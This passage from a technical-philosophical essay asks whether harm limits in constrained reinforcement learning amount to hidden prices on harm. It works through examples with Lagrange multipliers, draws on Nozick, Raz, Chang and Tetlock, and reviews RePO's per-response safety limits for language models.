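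### Trade-offs inside the limit

A critic can answer that a limit is a price in another form. Ray and colleagues say a human selects the limit, so someone has decided how much harm to allow, and an economist could infer a price from that decision. In the original example, a designer who sets the limit at 1 accepts the last 0.1 units of harm for 0.25 units of reward but refuses the next 0.1 on the same terms. The designer therefore seems to price each unit of harm at 2.5 units of reward.

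This reading assumes that the designer knows the terms before training, which is rarely true. If the reward rises tenfold and the designer leaves the limit at 1, the same reasoning changes the value of harm to 25, so the choice of limit doesn't reveal a constant price. But a designer who raises the limit whenever more reward is available is trading harm for reward at some rate, even though the algorithm only enforces each limit it is given.

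The critic's case is stronger for harm within the limit. Suppose a robot works near two people, and hurrying near either has a cost of 4. Hurrying near the first person brings a reward of 10, and hurrying near the second brings 20. With a limit of 1 on the total cost, the best policy hurries near the second person a quarter of the time and never near the first, so the second person bears all the permitted harm. If the reward for hurrying near the first person rises to 30, all the harm moves to that person. The total cost stays at 1, but the agent trades one person's safety for the other's according to which brings more reward.

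A single limit also lets a policy trade one kind of harm for another. In their Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues combine all the safety requirements into one constraint. The cost counts steps with at least one unsafe event, so knocking a fragile vase counts the same as entering a hazard, and a second unsafe event in the same step adds nothing.

Safety Gym also reports a separate cost for each kind of object, so a designer can set separate limits. Zhang and colleagues did this in a navigation task, with a limit of 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. When they enforced only one of the limits, the agent met it but failed to control the other kind of harm.

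Ray and colleagues defend thresholds by arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. If so, an agent that stays below the limit gives up no meaningful safety. That is plausible for a motor's temperature but much less so for injuries, because one injury is still worse than none.

### Side constraints

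Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) offers a stricter idea of what it means to protect someone. A University at Buffalo course page quotes his distinction between a "utilitarianism of rights" and a theory that treats rights as "side constraints upon the actions to be done". The goal of a utilitarianism of rights is to keep the total number of violations low, so it allows one violation that prevents several others. A side constraint forbids the act even to someone trying to reduce violations.

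Nozick's example is a mob that will kill and burn unless someone punishes a man known to be innocent. Punishing him would reduce the total number of violations, but a side constraint forbids it. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to Nozick, traces side constraints to people's capacity to shape their lives by their own plans, which makes it wrong to use them as means to others' ends.

By this standard, the limit in a CMDP doesn't protect anyone, because it applies to total cost. Suppose a robot arm can prevent an accident with a cost of 3 by knocking a worker aside, at a cost of 1. This lowers the expected cost by 2, so CPO's recovery step would make the arm more likely to do it. The recovery step doesn't use reward, but it still trades one person's injury against another's, so an infinite price on harm is not the same as a side constraint.

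Almost anything a robot does near people carries some chance of injury, so a side constraint that banned all such risk would stop it from moving. For the constraint to be workable, someone has to choose a numerical limit on the risk. Nozick also leaves open whether side constraints still hold when breaking one would prevent a catastrophe.

### Goods that have no exchange rate

Joseph Raz objects to the exchange rate itself. He thinks that refusing to measure companionship against money is part of being capable of companionship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls two goods incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. His view that some goods depend on the belief that they are incommensurable with others is known as constitutive incommensurability.

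Raz distinguishes between direct and indirect exchanges of goods like friendship for money, as Chang (2001) explains in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*. Many people who would refuse cash to end a friendship will move away from their friends for a better-paid job. Most people wouldn't take a lump sum to be exposed to a known carcinogen, but many accept a higher wage for a job that exposes them to one. For Raz, refusing the direct exchange shows respect for the good, while the indirect exchange is acceptable as part of balancing the different parts of a life.

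A limit on harm resembles the indirect exchange, because it lets a factory run with some risk but doesn't set a value for an injury. A penalized reward resembles the direct one, because it subtracts a stated amount for each injury. Someone who accepts Raz's view therefore has a reason to prefer a limit to a fixed penalty. The same view gives them little reason to prefer CPO to a learned multiplier, because CPO also weighs reward against cost in its updates and then discards the rate. The case for CRPO is stronger, since none of its updates contains a finite rate. But Raz was writing about people's choices, and it is unclear whether a number inside an optimizer expresses disrespect for anyone.

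Chang rejects the argument because someone can think that a friendship is worth more than a dollar and still be capable of friendship. Incomparability also holds equally in both directions, so believing that friendship can't be compared with money can't by itself express a high regard for friendship. She suggests that people who call friendship incomparable may mean that it is far better than money. They might also rank avoiding a direct exchange first, keeping the friendship second and having the money third. Raz accepts that such a ranking fits people's refusals to trade friendship for money but denies that it reflects how they value the two.

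Chang's point about symmetry applies to constrained training too. Once the policy is at its limit, no amount of reward justifies another unit of harm, but no similar limit protects the reward. Enforcing a limit is therefore closer to giving safety priority over reward than to treating the two as incomparable.

### Reactions to taboo trade-offs

People do react as Raz describes, whether or not his argument is sound. Fiske and Tetlock report in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people who are asked what their children are worth in money find the question morally offensive as well as confusing. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) measured such reactions experimentally in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They call a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important and refuses to trade it for ordinary goods.

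In one experiment, students from political groups rated ordinary purchases, such as a house, and taboo ones, such as votes, organs or the right to adopt a child. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones, though libertarians showed hardly any annoyance at the taboo purchases.

A second experiment, with 228 participants, is closer to the question of hidden prices. A hospital director could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants' outrage averaged 1.51 when the director quickly chose to save the boy, 3.43 when he made the same choice after long thought, and 5.71 when he thought for a long time and then chose the hospital's other needs. When the choice was instead between two children who needed the same liver, participants approved more of a director who took his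 time.

The participants therefore objected to the weighing as well as to its result. Similarly, a training log that shows 2.5 units of output per injury might offend people more than a CRPO log, even if both methods end with the same policy. That would be a poor reason to choose CRPO, since hiding the rate would not prevent any injuries. Tetlock and colleagues note that people may claim to give a value infinite weight but contradict this in their choices.

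### A limit of zero

A finite price can support even a limit of zero, which seems to rule out all trade-offs. In the example, any multiplier of 2.5 or more supports the ban. The required multiplier grows with the risky action's reward, reaching 25 when the reward is 100, so no finite price can enforce the ban against every possible reward.

Some bans have no finite price even at a fixed reward. Suppose the agent makes two decisions in a row. Each risky choice earns 5, and a harm of 1 occurs only if both choices are risky. If the network can't tell the two decisions apart, it has to use the same $p$ for both. The expected reward is then $10p$ and the expected cost is $p^2$. For a multiplier $\lambda$ of at least 5, the penalized reward is highest where

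$$\frac{d}{dp}\bigl(10p - \lambda p^2\bigr) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{5}{\lambda}.$$

A multiplier of 100 gives $p = 0.05$ and a multiplier of 1,000 gives $p = 0.005$, but no finite multiplier gives $p = 0$. The first small amount of risk adds reward at a rate of 10 and almost no harm, so it is worth taking at any finite multiplier. This is consistent with the theory of finite CMDPs, in which the agent can choose separately in each state. An agent that could tell the decisions apart would take the risk only once and earn 5 without causing harm, and that policy is optimal for any multiplier of 5 or more.

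In the version with a shared $p$, a barrier method cannot start, because no policy lies strictly inside a limit of zero. A learned multiplier keeps rising, but ever more slowly. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting value of zero, the multiplier is about 19 after 1,000 rounds, when $p$ is about 0.26. After a million rounds it is about 196, and $p$ is about 0.026. The multiplier is always a tenth of the total harm so far, so the total harm after a million rounds is about 1,960, and it grows without bound.

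CPO does much better here. At a small $p$, it predicts, using a straight line, that halving $p$ would remove all the cost, so each update halves $p$ and doubles the implied price. Starting from $p = 0.05$, the price goes from 100 to 200 to 400, and the expected costs of all the policies from then on total less than 0.004. The calculation assumes exact gradients, but it shows that a method can approach an infinite price quickly if it doesn't have to build that price up from past harm.

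### Priority, removal and per-case limits

If even a ban can have a finite price, a designer who wants no trade-offs might change the rule instead of the algorithm. Chang mentions lexical superiority, in which no amount of one good can match any amount of another. In training, the corresponding rule would be to find the policies with the lowest cost, then pick whichever of them has the highest reward. This ranks safety above reward without putting them on a common scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some authors reserve the word "incommensurable" for such cases.

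Lexical priority passes the reward test at any scale, but it gives up a lot of reward. Suppose the example also had a cautious action with a reward of 9 and a cost of 0.0001. The rule would reject it in favor of the safe action, which earns nothing. Exact ties are also rare when an algorithm has to estimate costs, so reward would seldom affect the choice, and noise could decide between equally safe policies.

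A threshold removes most of these problems. If safety has priority only until the cost is down to $d$, the best policy is the one with the highest reward among all those within that limit. This is the constrained problem, so an ordinary CMDP is already a form of lexical priority, with a threshold that someone has to choose.

Removing forbidden actions comes closest to Nozick's side constraints. Ray and colleagues mention methods that replace an unsafe action with the nearest one the system predicts to be safe, and others in which a human overrides the agent. Achiam and colleagues describe a design by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues in which a neural network learns what the agent should try to do, while a planner that does not learn chooses the final movement and enforces safety. In the running example, removing the risky action leaves only the safe one, however large the reward, so the agent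 needs no multiplier and has no trading rate for the risky action.

However, the designer has to know which actions to remove. In the problem with two decisions, neither risky choice is harmful by itself. Banning both gives up 5 units of reward without improving safety, while banning only the second requires an agent that can tell them apart. When harm is uncertain, the system also needs another limit, on how likely the harm may be. Ray and colleagues add that methods that correct actions can be sensitive to how the designer represents them.

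Per-case limits keep the CMDP's numerical costs but restrict how the agent can spread the harm. For the robot that works near two people, the designer could replace the total limit of 1 with a limit of 0.5 for each person. The best policy then hurries near each of them an eighth of the time and earns a reward of 3.75 instead of 5. The two limits have shadow prices of 2.5 and 5, so moving some of the permitted harm from the first person to the second would raise the reward, but the limits forbid it.

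How much protection this gives depends on whether the limit applies to each state or each run. Ray and colleagues mention work that limits the expected cost in every state. In the one-state example that changes nothing, because the agent could still take the risky action a quarter of the time. A limit of 1 on the cost of each run would rule out the risky action, since its cost is 4.

### Per-response limits for language models

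*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies a per-case limit to language models. A reward model scores how helpful a response is, and a cost model scores how harmful it is. A cost of zero or less counts as safe. The usual constraint keeps the average cost at or below zero. If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets this constraint even though the second response is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

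Their method, RePO, replaces each cost $C$ with its positive part, $[C]_+$, so very safe responses no longer earn credit that offsets unsafe ones. The average of $[C]_+$ is zero only if every response is safe. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers a batch of prompts, and the algorithm sorts the responses into safe and unsafe.
2. For safe responses, the update raises only the reward.
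3. For unsafe responses, it raises the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, divided by $1 + \lambda$ to keep the two groups on the same scale.
4. The algorithm adds a multiple of the average $[C]_+$ to $\lambda$, up to a maximum.

Peng and colleagues say that $\lambda$ is not a Lagrange multiplier, because it can never fall. They avoid the usual primal-dual approach because, with a strict limit on every response, there may be no policy strictly inside the limit. But RePO still stores $\lambda$ between updates and adjusts it according to the harm, and for unsafe responses $\lambda$ is the exchange rate between reward and cost. As with any capped multiplier, its maximum also sets a rate at which the model can trade cost against reward.

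Even without the maximum, no finite $\lambda$ would enforce the limit exactly. The objective includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best policy gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\,[C(x,y)]_+}{\beta}\right),$$

where $R$ is the reward. This is never zero for a response that the original model could give. Suppose the original model gives two responses equally often, one of them safe and the other with 10 more reward and a cost of 4. With $\beta = 1$, a $\lambda$ of 3 leaves the unsafe response at 12 percent, and a $\lambda$ of 5 leaves it at about 0.005 percent.

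Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF, which uses PPO and a learned multiplier to limit the average cost. The table shows the share of responses that the cost model and GPT-4 each rated safe. GPT-4 rated responses to a largely different set of prompts than the cost model did.

| Original model | Training | Average cost (limit 0) | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
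| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the smaller model, Llama3.2-3B, had an average cost well below the limit even though almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe, because the safe responses offset them. In another test, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below zero although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training with the limit on average cost made it no safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

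RePO also raised the average reward, which measures helpfulness, by 1.01 on Alpaca-7B and 0.16 on Llama3.2-3B, while Safe RLHF lowered it on both. But RePO did not meet its own limit. The cost model it was trained against still rated 4 and 9 percent of the two models' responses unsafe, and GPT-4 rated 28 and 31 percent unsafe.
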